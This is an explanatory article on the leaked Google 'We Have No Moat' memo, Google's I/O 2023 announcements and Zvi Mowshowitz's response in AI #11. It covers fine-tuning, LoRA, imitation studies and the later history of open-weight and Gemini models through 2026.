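# The "We Have No Moat" memo, Google I/O and Zvi Mowshowitz's "AI #11" (May 2023)

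## What the leaked Google memo argued

On 4 May 2023, the consulting firm SemiAnalysis published an internal Google document titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". Its author, a Google engineer, argued that AI models anyone could download were overtaking those of Google and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Six days later, Google presented its AI plans at I/O, its annual developer conference. Around 11 May, Zvi Mowshowitz rejected the memo's argument in *AI #11* and wrote that the world would be in grave danger if it were right.

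Mowshowitz is an American writer and former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering. His weekly roundup covers AI news under about thirty headings, including everyday uses of chatbots, jobs, regulation, and the dispute over whether AI could kill everyone. He quotes other people's posts from that week and responds to them.

The word "moat" comes from the investor Warren Buffett. Daniel (2023) explained in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory* that a company's profits are a castle, and a moat is any lasting advantage that keeps competitors from taking them. That advantage can be size, patents, a high cost of entry or a trusted brand.

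### The leak and the author

*Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023), published by SemiAnalysis, says that an anonymous person shared the memo on a public Discord server and gave permission to republish it. Patel and Ahmad said they had verified its authenticity and had only changed the formatting and removed links to internal pages. They described it as one employee's opinion and said that neither they nor the other researchers they had asked agreed with it.

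A day later, Bloomberg's *'We have no secret sauce'* (Love, Metz and Alba, 2023) identified the employee as Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer who had posted the document on an internal Google system in early April. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that colleagues had since shared it thousands of times. Sernau did not respond to Bloomberg's questions, and Google's spokesperson did not comment on the document's content.

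The early-April date doesn't quite fit the timeline at the end of the memo, which runs to 15 April. But in the body, Sernau says he is "barely a month" past an event in early March, so he probably wrote the argument in early April and kept adding to the timeline. Bloomberg and Fortune both give the early-April date, and neither addresses the discrepancy.

### Weights, base models and fine-tuning

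A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word (a "token"), that could come next. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function, called the model's weights. Whoever has the weights can run the model and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps them private, and everyone else uses the model through the developer's service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Sernau and most writers of 2023 called these models "open source", though the licences were often stricter than that term suggests.

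Training happens in two stages that require very different amounts of computation. In the first, the developer trains the model on an enormous body of text to produce a base model, which can continue a text plausibly but has not learned to behave as an assistant. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta trained such a model, with 13 billion weights, on a trillion tokens in 135,168 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised processor). Developing all four models in the family occupied 2,048 processors for about five months.

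The second stage, fine-tuning, continues the training on a small set of examples of the desired behaviour. For Vicuna, one of the chatbots that Sernau cited, this took eight GPUs one day, or 192 GPU-hours, about a seven-hundredth of what Meta had used to train the base model. Sernau's argument depends on fine-tuning being cheap once somebody has paid for a good base model and its weights are publicly available.

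### Seven weeks of models built on LLaMA

Meta launched LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in sizes of 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights, and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. Meta had trained the models on far more text than was usual for their size, which made them more capable than other models that small. Touvron and colleagues reported that the 13-billion version ran on a single processor and beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model from 2020, on most tests. Somebody leaked the weights on 3 March, according to the memo's timeline, or in February, according to Bloomberg. The licence still forbade commercial use, but anybody could now experiment with the models.

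Ten days after LLaMA leaked, Stanford researchers released its first well-known descendant, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). They had one of OpenAI's models write 52,000 instructions with answers, for less than $500, and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them for less than $100. Training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one is called imitation, or distillation. In a blind comparison judged by the project's five student authors, Alpaca won 90 times and OpenAI's model 89 times.

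Vicuna followed the same plan with better training data, about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) puts the cost of training the 13-billion-parameter version at about $300. Its makers had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, grade several chatbots' answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total came to 92% of ChatGPT's. They called this evaluation "non-scientific" and noted that GPT-4 graded mathematics and code poorly. Sernau also thought the method suspect, but he opened his argument with the results. Willison's *Leaked Google document* (2023) describes the chart, which puts LLaMA at 68%, Alpaca at 76%, Vicuna at 92%, Google's chatbot Bard at 93% and ChatGPT at 100%. Sernau had added labels putting Alpaca two weeks after LLaMA and Vicuna one week after Alpaca. He dated Vicuna to 19 March, but its makers' announcement is dated 30 March, seventeen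 days after Alpaca's, so the second label understates the gap.

*Koala* (Geng, Gudibande and colleagues, 2023) describes a Berkeley model trained for under $100. About a hundred paid raters from outside the project compared its answers with ChatGPT's on 180 questions that real users had posted online. In more than half the cases, the raters preferred Koala or called a tie. The team had first removed all programming questions because the raters could not reliably judge the answers.

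The last entry in the timeline, for 15 April, is Open Assistant. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, recruited over 13,500 volunteers to write and rank conversations, so most of their 161,443 messages came from people rather than a stronger model. Sernau reported that human judges chose the resulting chatbot 48.3% of the time and ChatGPT 51.7%. Heise's *OpenAssistant* adds that the figure is for a version built on Pythia, a base model unconnected with LLaMA, and that the judges may have liked it partly because it refused fewer requests than ChatGPT, in which case the near-tie partly reflects restrictions rather than ability.

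### LoRA and quantisation

Two techniques brought this work within reach of people with one good computer. The first, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, cuts the cost of altering a model. The weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. As the model processes text, it turns each token into a list of numbers x and multiplies it by a matrix W. Full fine-tuning adjusts every entry of W. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave W as it is and train a small correction beside it, so that the model computes with

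W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Their product has the same shape as W, but training only has to find r × (d + k) numbers instead of d × k. The rank r is a small number that the user picks.

A typical matrix in the smallest LLaMA measures 4096 by 4096, so it has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 8, which *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses as an example, B and A together have 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 entries, or 256 times fewer. However, a rank-8 correction can shift the output along only eight independent directions out of 4096. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a trained model needs few directions, and in their tests LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning or better.

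The method also shrank the file that stores one adapted version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A user can add BA to W so that the model runs exactly as fast as before, and can later subtract BA and add a different correction. In March 2023 the programmer Eric Wang published code that used this method to do Alpaca's training within hours on a single gaming graphics card. People could also share the small files without sharing Meta's weights, and Sernau took this to mean that the files were outside Meta's licence.

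Quantisation reduces the memory needed to run a model. Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so 13 billion weights take up about 26 gigabytes, more than the memory of most home computers at the time. A weight rounded to one of sixteen levels needs only 4 bits, which shrinks the same model to 6.5 gigabytes. Real files are slightly larger because they also store a scaling factor for each small block of weights. The rounding loses some accuracy, but generally little compared with the space it saves.

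By this arithmetic, the smallest LLaMA needs about 3.4 gigabytes of memory. In the second week of March, Artem Andreenko got it to run on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer with 4 gigabytes. Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* gives its speed as ten seconds per token, which is far too slow to use. A few days later, a phone ran it at one token per second. By the memo's timeline, Georgi Gerganov had a 4-bit LLaMA running at a practical speed on a MacBook's ordinary processor on 18 March.

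### The argument, premise by premise

Sernau conceded in his memo that Google's models were still slightly better, but he wrote that the gap was closing astonishingly fast. Outsiders, he argued, were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time, had 540 billion parameters.

The evidence for a small gap came almost entirely from ordinary chat, graded by another model, by the developers themselves or by raters who saw no programming questions. Harder tests of the base models showed a larger gap. Touvron and colleagues reported that the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 46.9% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, while PaLM scored 69.3%. On school mathematics problems, the scores were 17.8% and 56.5%. Vicuna and Koala both started from that LLaMA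 model, and researchers tested only after the leak whether imitation could close such a gap.

"We Have No Moat" also argued that cheap improvements to a model accumulate. One contributor can train a model to follow instructions, another can add dialogue, and a third can add reasoning or tool use, without anyone paying for another full training run. A company that trains a large new model from scratch discards these improvements.

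Sernau then argued that fast experimentation would eventually outweigh the head start of a bigger model. A LoRA update cost about $100 and took less than a day, so thousands of people could try ideas in parallel and their improvements would add up. His precedent was Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model that had gathered user interfaces, marketplaces and product integrations that OpenAI's closed DALL-E never got, though he allowed that language models might turn out differently. The weak point in this argument is that LoRA also works on large models. Hu and colleagues developed it with GPT-3 in mind, and their largest savings are for that model's 175 billion weights. A company that can adjust a large model cheaply does not have to choose between size and speed. Sernau's case is better on the narrower point that such a company may still be slower than a crowd at finding out which adjustments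 are worth making.

Sernau argued that Google could not keep its methods secret, because its researchers regularly left for other companies and took what they knew with them. In effect, Google was already sharing everything with OpenAI. He also argued that research institutions around the world were building on one another's published work and covering more ground than any one company could, and that private individuals could experiment with leaked weights at home with little risk of being sued.

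The memo concludes that people will not pay for a restricted model when free, unrestricted ones are comparable in quality. Mowshowitz answered that he would gladly pay for a slightly better one. But Sernau's claim is conditional, and if the free models are not comparable, departing staff and fast iteration will not bring customers over to them.

### Do fine-tunes stack?

The second premise has a mathematical argument attached. A single LoRA update has low rank, but, Sernau wrote, "their sum need not be", so that many small updates could in time amount to an unrestricted change of the model. The mathematics is correct. The rank of a sum can be as high as the sum of the ranks, and 512 updates of rank 8 can therefore reach the full rank of a 4096 by 4096 matrix. (They would contain 33.5 million numbers between them, twice as many as the matrix itself.)

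But rank measures only how many directions a change can take, not whether the change is good. A matrix of random numbers almost certainly has full rank too, and adding a large one to W would wreck the model.

Updates that help separately can also do harm together. Suppose a model has a single weight, now at 0, whose best value is 1, and the error is the squared distance from 1. Two people fine-tune it independently, and each finds the correction +1, which alone would reduce the error from 1 to 0. Adding both corrections moves the weight to 2 and the error back to 1. Adding a third raises the error to 4. Contributors avoid this if they work in sequence, each starting from the previous person's result, which is closer to what Sernau had in mind. But later training can then erode what earlier training taught, and the work loses some of the parallel speed that his third premise depends on.

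The models in the memo's own timeline are weak evidence for stacking in this sense. Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala each started from Meta's original weights. Vicuna improved on Alpaca's training code and Koala reused Alpaca's data, so code and data accumulated, but weight updates mostly did not. Adding more data may not help either. Geng and colleagues trained one version of Koala only on conversations with ChatGPT and another on those plus about twice as much openly available data. Contrary to their expectations, the second did slightly worse, though they cautioned that the difference might not be significant. This is only indirect evidence about stacking, because the experiment combined datasets rather than LoRA updates, but a community that pools its contributions faces much the same problem.

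### The advice to Google

Sernau wanted Google to learn from outside work rather than try harder to win the race. He also wanted it to make it easy for other companies to connect their products to its own, and to treat small models as more than an afterthought. Above all, he wanted Google to publish the weights of small versions of its language models. This meant giving up some control, but he thought it was already impossible to control how people use models, because anyone whose use was forbidden could download an alternative.

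In return, Google would own the ecosystem, as it did with its Chrome browser and Android phone system. When outsiders build on a company's platform, the company sets the direction and can take their improvements into its products, which gives it a lasting advantage over competitors. So despite its title, the memo proposes a moat, based on other people's habits and tools rather than secret technology.

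Sernau argued that Meta was the one clear winner so far, though unintentionally. The leaked model was Meta's, most of the new work used its architecture, and nothing stopped the company from using that work in its products. This was largely right for code and methods, and Meta's ban on commercial use did not apply to Meta itself. But Meta could not simply have put Alpaca on the market either, because, as Taori and colleagues pointed out, its training examples came from an OpenAI model whose terms of use prohibited developing competitors to OpenAI.

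## What Google announced at I/O on 10 May 2023

Google uses I/O to present new products to the public and to developers who build on Android, its cloud service and its other platforms. The 2023 event took place about a month after Sernau wrote his memo, but it was not a reply to him. A month is too short to train a large language model and build it into two dozen products, and a small group of developers had been trying Google's PaLM models since March, according to *Introducing PaLM 2* (Ghahramani, 2023). The announcements show where Google stood on questions that Sernau had raised, such as how big its models should be and how much control outsiders should have over them.

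### PaLM 2

The main announcement was PaLM 2, which came in four sizes called Gecko, Otter, Bison and Unicorn. Ghahramani, a vice president at Google DeepMind, the company's research division, wrote that Gecko, the smallest, could run on a phone offline. 9to5Google gives its speed as 20 tokens per second on recent phones, which is faster than most people read. According to Sernau, hobbyists had already got a model running on a Pixel 6 phone at 5 tokens per second. But Google did not disclose how many weights Gecko has, so comparing the two speeds does not show whose engineering was better.

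Ghahramani attributed much of the improvement over PaLM to the training data. Text in more than 100 languages made the model better at translating idioms and riddles. Scientific papers and web pages with formulas helped with logic and mathematics, and the model learned programming languages, including Python and Fortran, from public source code.

He gave no benchmark scores. LifeArchitect (2023), in *The Memo*, a newsletter unconnected with Sernau's document, reported from Google's technical paper that PaLM 2 scored 90.9% on WinoGrande, against 87.5% for GPT-4. WinoGrande tests common sense with sentences such as "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the model has to work out whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. Guessing gets 50%. PaLM 2 therefore made about a quarter fewer errors than GPT-4, but a test of single sentences is a poor guide to long conversations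 or programming. LifeArchitect claimed only that PaLM 2 was ahead "in some tests".

Google also kept quiet about the model's size. Ghahramani told reporters that "larger is not always better", and TechCrunch noted that the company gave no parameter count. A week later, according to LifeArchitect, the broadcaster CNBC confirmed figures of 340 billion weights, presumably for the largest version, and 3.6 trillion tokens of training text. These figures allow an estimate of the computation involved. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations needed to train a language model at

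6 × weights × tokens

because each token costs about two operations per weight when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct the weights. For PaLM 2 this comes to about 7.3 × 10²⁴ operations. PaLM had 540 billion weights but only 780 billion tokens of text, which gives 2.5 × 10²⁴. So Google probably spent about three times as much computation on PaLM 2 and ended up with a model 37% smaller. A smaller model costs less every time somebody uses it, which matters a great deal to a company that wants to put it into Gmail.

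Meta had made the same trade-off with LLaMA, the hobbyists' favourite model. PaLM 2, with 340 billion weights, was still 26 times the size of the 13-billion-weight LLaMA model behind Vicuna and Koala.

### Bard, Search, Gmail and the cloud

Google said that more than 25 products and features ran on PaLM 2. One was Bard, the chatbot it had launched in March as an experiment. *Google Adds AI Inside and Out*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Bard now ran entirely on the new model and that Google had dropped the waiting list and opened it to 180 countries, though not to Canada or the European Union.

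In Gmail, a button labelled "Help me write" would draft whole emails. Google's example was a traveller whose airline had cancelled a flight and sent a voucher. The traveller types that they want a full refund, and the program writes the request, taking the flight details from the airline's message. Google Docs would get the same button, and Google's spreadsheet and presentation programs would get tools for making tables and images. An experimental version of Google Search would write an answer to the user's question as well as listing pages. Project Tailwind, a smaller experiment, was a notebook program that answered questions from the user's own documents. Most of this was not yet open to everyone, and people had to sign up for the Search and Workspace features through a testing programme called Labs.

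Businesses could use PaLM 2 through Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for building AI products, and fine-tune it on their own data. As examples of fine-tuning, Google presented Sec-PaLM, which analyses malicious code, and Med-PaLM 2, which answers medical questions. Google reported that medical fine-tuning had cut inaccurate reasoning to a ninth of the base model's level, and that Med-PaLM 2 was the first language model to reach "expert" level on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Sernau had praised fine-tuning as the outsiders' great advantage, but Google was also using it, on a much stronger base model.

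### Gemini and the marking of generated images

Google also described Gemini, a model still in training. Google had designed it from the start to handle images as well as text and to work with other software, and said it was "built to enable future innovations, like memory and planning". Google promised to release it in several sizes after fine-tuning and safety tests. Google assigned the work to Google DeepMind, which it had just formed by merging its two main AI research groups, Brain and DeepMind.

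Google promised to label the images its models generate with watermarks and metadata. A watermark hides information in the picture itself and survives modest editing. Metadata is stored in the file alongside the picture, and Google said it would attach it to every image its AI produced. Metadata is weaker because a screenshot doesn't preserve it. Neither helps with images from other companies' models, and anyone who runs an open-weight image model at home can leave the watermark out.

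### How the plans compare with the memo's advice

The plans matched only part of Sernau's advice. Google now had a model small enough for a phone and let customers fine-tune its models, but it published no weights, which was what Sernau cared about most. A company that fine-tunes PaLM 2 on Google's servers gets a better tool for itself, but nobody else can take the result and improve it further, as Stanford's students did with LLaMA. Google also learns much less from such customers than Meta was learning from strangers. (It did later publish the weights of small models, under the name Gemma.)

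Gemini conflicted with the memo more directly. Sernau had warned against training large new models from scratch, and Google was training one with the combined staff of its two research groups.

Google relied instead on the reach of its existing products. Fifteen of them each had more than half a billion users, and six had more than two billion. In their article on I/O, DeepLearning.AI's writers cited these products in response to the leaked memo and wrote that they increasingly saw "distribution as a moat". I think this is right, but it doesn't answer Sernau's main claim, which was about whose models would be better. Reach can protect Google even if he was right, because someone who sees "Help me write" in Gmail doesn't need to look for a model. It protects Google less among programmers, who can compare several models on price and quality. Sernau would hardly have objected to the point about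 distribution, since he had cited Chrome and Android as examples of the value of owning a platform.

### Mowshowitz's verdict

Mowshowitz watched an edited recording of the presentation and was unimpressed. To him it felt like "a forced smile", with Google straining to be excited about things that would have been exciting four months earlier. He already had access to most of the features shown, and he doubted that automatic spreadsheet templates and speaker notes would save anyone work overall.

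Mowshowitz liked some of the plans. Written answers in Search seemed good to him, provided they didn't delay the page or make it jump while he was scrolling, and provided Google delivered what it had shown. He had long meant to fine-tune a model but had never got round to it, so he thought an easier way to do it on Vertex could matter a lot even if it did nothing new. His reaction to Tailwind was "Yes, please", and he especially liked that it showed which passages of the user's own notes an answer came from.

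He was complaining as a heavy user who kept up with every new tool. Most of the people who would find the new button in Gmail had no such tools, so the presentation could matter commercially even if it showed him nothing new. His complaint does count against the idea that Google was ahead technically.

Mowshowitz tried the new version of Bard and got the answer that a dollar in 2020 had less purchasing power than a dollar in 2021, because inflation had raised prices. Prices had risen, but that means the 2020 dollar bought more.

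The users Mowshowitz quoted disagreed about how good Bard had become. Bindu Reddy, who runs an AI company, found it significantly better than GPT-4, especially in long conversations that required reasoning, though she preferred ChatGPT for fiction and rap battles. James Hong checked Bard regularly and saw no such improvement. Joe Devon thought it had improved but was not better than GPT-4, and found it jarring that Bard paused and then displayed its whole answer at once. Arthur Lee also still preferred GPT-4, and Mowshowitz added that many others had said much the same. These are impressions from a Twitter thread, and nobody in it compared the two chatbots on a fixed set of questions. But most people who replied disagreed with Reddy, and one good result on WinoGrande is weak evidence against their view.

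Mowshowitz's most serious remark was about Gemini, Google's next model, which the company said it was designing with memory and planning in view. He told anyone who hoped that AI would lack these abilities to "either despair or find another hope". Some people had been comforted that the chatbots of the time only answered one message after another, since a system that remembers little and makes no plans of its own can hardly pursue a harmful goal over weeks. That hope depended on developers not wanting to build more capable systems of this kind, or not managing to. The announcement showed that Google wanted to, but not that it could, and its wording left open whether Gemini itself would have these abilities.

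### From Tailwind and Bard to Gemini 4

Two months after the conference, Google renamed Tailwind NotebookLM and opened it to a small group of users in the United States, as Martin and Johnson (2023) announced in *Introducing NotebookLM*. The program summarises Google Docs that the user picks, answers questions about them and suggests ideas. It quotes the documents so that the user can check each answer. Martin and Johnson thought that tying the model to chosen sources reduced invented answers, but they still told users to check. By the general US release, Google had moved both NotebookLM and Bard to a version of Gemini, as 9to5Google reported in *Google launches NotebookLM powered by Gemini Pro, drops waitlist*.

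Mitchell (2026), in *NotebookLM Is Getting a New Name*, reports that Bard became Gemini in 2024. NotebookLM became Gemini Notebook in July 2026. Woodward (2026), in *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*, put its users at more than 30 million people and 600,000 organisations, and announced that each notebook would get its own cloud computer on which the program can write and run code. Thirty million users is a lot for an experiment by a small team, but the item Mowshowitz liked best has stayed small by Google's standards, since fifteen Google products had each passed half a billion users by 2023.

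Google's models have had a less even history. By September 2026 the company had fallen behind Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*. On 30 September it released Gemini 4 Argon, at first only to a small group of cybersecurity partners, according to Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combines the results of several benchmarks into one index, gave the model 53 points in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous large model.

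Gemini 4 Carbon came four weeks later and ranked first on a revised version of the index, nine points above Argon, as Artificial Analysis reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). It also did well at avoiding the kind of failing that Mowshowitz had caught in Bard. On a test of factual knowledge, Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, gave false answers to 11% of the rest, and declined to answer the others. The same rate of false answers was 50% for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Only Argon did better than Carbon, at 4%.

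Only selected users had access to Carbon at that point. Google opened it to everyone on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026), but no longer had the lead by 18 November, when it released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. Neon scored slightly higher than Carbon but came third, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Google's advantage was price. As a coding agent, a program that carries out programming jobs in many steps by itself, Neon scored about the same as Fable 5.2 and cost $6.86 per task against $15.47. EconoTimes' *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update* (2026), dated 4 December, lists no Gemini 4 model newer than those from November.

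These agents also support what Mowshowitz wrote about Gemini. Neon works for about 21 minutes on an average task in the index, so people can no longer reassure themselves that AI systems only answer one message at a time.

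## Were open models overtaking Google and OpenAI?

Mowshowitz thought open models were not overtaking Google and OpenAI. He thought the memo assumed its conclusion, because its argument works only if free models are already about as good as paid ones and stay that way. Where open models came close, they did so because Meta had supplied a base model that was not far behind. He granted that outside developers were better than Meta at building tools and at getting models to run on less hardware. But he expected Google and OpenAI to copy those developers' best idea, cheap fine-tuning, and asked what was stopping Google from using LoRA.

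The base model was much harder to copy. *AI #11* quotes the researcher Armen Aghajanyan, who guessed that perhaps a couple of hundred people in the world could train a model as good as GPT-3.5.

Mowshowitz responded to the memo's chart by arguing that a test on which Google's Bard gets 93% must be very easy, and that a model only as good as Bard wasn't ready for use. If he was wrong about the test, Bard was improving faster than the open models. He believed open models did relatively worse on harder tasks, but he gave no figures. Meta's own results support him, since the LLaMA model Vicuna was built on scored far below PaLM on exam questions and school mathematics.

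He also disagreed about what customers would pay for. He was paying OpenAI $20 a month, and wrote that he would start thinking about stopping when a free model was easy to install, had the same features and reached the level of "GPT-3.95". He would pay for an assistant built into his email and documents even if free models did the core tasks equally well.

Sernau had cited as a precedent the open image model Stable Diffusion, which had attracted far more outside tools than OpenAI's DALL-E. Mowshowitz instead compared its pictures with those of Midjourney, another closed image generator. He had Stable Diffusion on his own computer and liked it, but said it was "not even close" to Midjourney 5.1. He still saw good reasons to use Stable Diffusion, such as privacy, experiments with customisation and subjects that Midjourney forbids. The two comparisons are compatible, because an open model can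 have the livelier community while a closed one makes better pictures, and people who mainly want good pictures will pay for them.

Mowshowitz was least sure about customisation. He expected companies to want models that were tuned to their own needs and that they could give confidential information without disclosing it to outsiders. Models with downloadable weights suit this well, because a company can run them on its own machines. The investor Gil Dibner predicted that nearly all business use would move from services like OpenAI's to companies' own models. Mowshowitz expected quite a lot of this, alongside customised models from Microsoft, OpenAI and Google.

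### What the ratings implied

*AI #11* also contains better evidence than the chart, in a section on new products. A public leaderboard showed users two anonymous answers to their own question and asked which was better. It turned the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often each side wins. Mowshowitz cited 1274 for GPT-4, 1155 for GPT-3.5 and 1083 for an open model, evidently Vicuna-13B, which had led the list before closed models joined it. If the opponent's rating is higher by D points, the expected share of wins, counting a tie as half a win, is

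1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Against GPT-4, D is 191 and the open model should win 25% of comparisons. Against GPT-3.5, D is 72 and the share is 40%.

Winning 40% of comparisons with GPT-3.5 is respectable for a model that cost about $300 to fine-tune. But GPT-3.5 powered the free version of ChatGPT, so Vicuna was losing to another free product. GPT-4, which people paid for, beat Vicuna three times out of four. Mowshowitz put the open model at "GPT-3.3 or so". On the same scale, his GPT-3.95 would have a rating of about 1262 and win 48% of comparisons with GPT-4. Taken literally, his threshold required a free model to be almost indistinguishable from the paid one before he would consider cancelling.

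### Willison, Wildeford and Hassabis

Simon Willison, a programmer who had been writing about running language models at home, read the memo much more favourably. He called it the most interesting piece of writing on language models he had seen in a while, and thought its analysis would hold up even if the document turned out to be fake. He was most impressed by the claim that LoRA updates stack. If they do, he reasoned, the ability to train a large model from scratch is much less of an advantage than people had thought. His conclusion depends mostly on that claim, and there was little evidence for it in the models of spring 2023. Willison also quoted Sernau's prediction that open models would eventually eclipse OpenAI's unless the company changed its stance.

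Mowshowitz credits the forecaster Peter Wildeford as the first person he saw willing to call the memo nonsense. Wildeford estimated that "~90%" of it was nonsense, possibly 95%. He argued that if Google and OpenAI had no moat, they must be remarkably incompetent at spending more than a billion dollars on talent and computing. He also joked that he had built a Twitter clone over a weekend and concluded that Twitter had no moat. The joke is the better argument. Large companies do sometimes waste billions, which weakens the first argument, but a copy of Twitter's software lacks Twitter's users. Similarly, a chatbot that resembles ChatGPT in conversation may lack most of what ChatGPT can do.

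In a July 2023 interview for The Verge's *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought the memo was real and disagreed with its conclusions, though he hadn't read it in detail. According to *Demis Hassabis is confident in Google's AI future*, he was counting on the competitive nature of Google's researchers. His disagreement is weak evidence against the memo, since the head of a company's AI research could hardly have agreed with it publicly.

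### An experiment with imitation

Later in May 2023, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley tested the idea behind Alpaca and Vicuna in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. The paper cited the leaked memo as an example of the growing belief that closed models would soon have no advantage. Several of the researchers had used the same method to build Koala.

Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion weights on conversations with ChatGPT that people had posted online, using between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens. About 70 paid raters then compared the results with ChatGPT's answers to 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. The raters judged about 70% of the imitation model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. The researchers write that the quality surprised them at first.

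They then gave the models tests with right and wrong answers, covering factual knowledge, exam questions and programming. Broad imitation didn't improve scores on any of them and sometimes lowered them. On Natural Questions, which asks for facts found in Wikipedia, the 13-billion-weight LLaMA scored 20 before imitation and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. More imitation data didn't help, but larger base models improved both the test scores and the raters' opinions.

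The raters had been judging style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also did so 13% of the time before imitation training and 81% of the time after the most training. The share of its answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model both explained the difference between two machine-learning methods with an opening paragraph, a list and a summary, but ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct and the imitation model's was completely wrong. A rater who doesn't know the subject or doesn't check the answers can't tell which is correct.

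Imitation did work on a narrow target. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions. Training on those raised the same LLaMA model's score from 20 to 27, compared with ChatGPT's 31. Matching ChatGPT at everything this way would require a large set of examples for every kind of task. The researchers' largest general collection was about 1/6,700 the size of the trillion tokens on which Meta had trained LLaMA. They concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from its first training run, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to draw on that knowledge.

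The experiment weakens the memo's argument in two ways. Sernau's evidence that the gap was small came from the same sort of chat comparison that had misled the study's raters. And if quick, cheap fine-tunes mostly improve style, then thousands of people making them will not overtake a company with a better base model, however fast they work. But the study tried only the simplest form of imitation, on models of at most 13 billion weights, and Gudibande and colleagues wrote that better ways of choosing examples, or of using the stronger model's feedback, might change the result.

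But their conclusion also implies that Sernau would be right if someone published the weights of a strong base model. A company's base model protects it, because only a group with an equally good one can cheaply match its chatbot by copying the manner and persona. Publishing the weights would give everyone such a model.

### Who released strong base models

Meta did so within weeks, releasing Llama 2 in July 2023 under a licence that allowed most commercial use. By 1 August, Willison had published instructions for running it on a Mac. A year later, Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion weights.

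Google and OpenAI eventually took part of Sernau's advice. Google began publishing small models called Gemma in 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines scores from many benchmarks into a single index, gives the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 of June 2024 a score of 119.5. The GPT-4 of a year earlier has 121.8, and the margins of error overlap. This result supports Sernau's argument that small models deserved more attention from Google. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and the closed GPT-5 two days later. They score 140.8 and 150.0, so the model OpenAI gave away was useful but clearly weaker than the one it sold.

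The most capable open-weight models now came from China. In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes it as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 is built on, scores 133.1 on Epoch AI's index, against 126.0 for the first GPT-4. It took about a sixth as much computation to train as GPT-4 did.

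Meta, which Sernau had called the clear winner, moved toward closed models. Epoch AI lists Meta's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through the company's service. Muse Spark scored 155.1, while that month's best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6. By December 2026 the leading American open-weight model came from Amazon.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, drew attention in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding on Arena, the successor to the leaderboard that Mowshowitz had cited. In October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3 with 3 trillion weights. Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) reported that it scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis'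 index. An open developer had therefore overtaken OpenAI on one respected measure, but only until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Sernau had in mind one person with an evening and a good laptop, but the companies whose open models came close to the frontier did large training runs of their own and then published the resulting models. Even at 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 1.5 terabytes, about 230 times as much as the 13-billion-weight models of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that an earlier and less capable model, Kimi K2.5, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. By the rule of thumb used above for PaLM 2, that is over seventy times the figure for the 13-billion-weight LLaMA.

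People disagree about how much these models also owe to imitation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, from British and American government institutes, reports that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. That would fit the Berkeley finding that imitation helped only with the kinds of task the examples covered, but uneven scores alone don't prove copying.

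### How far behind are open models?

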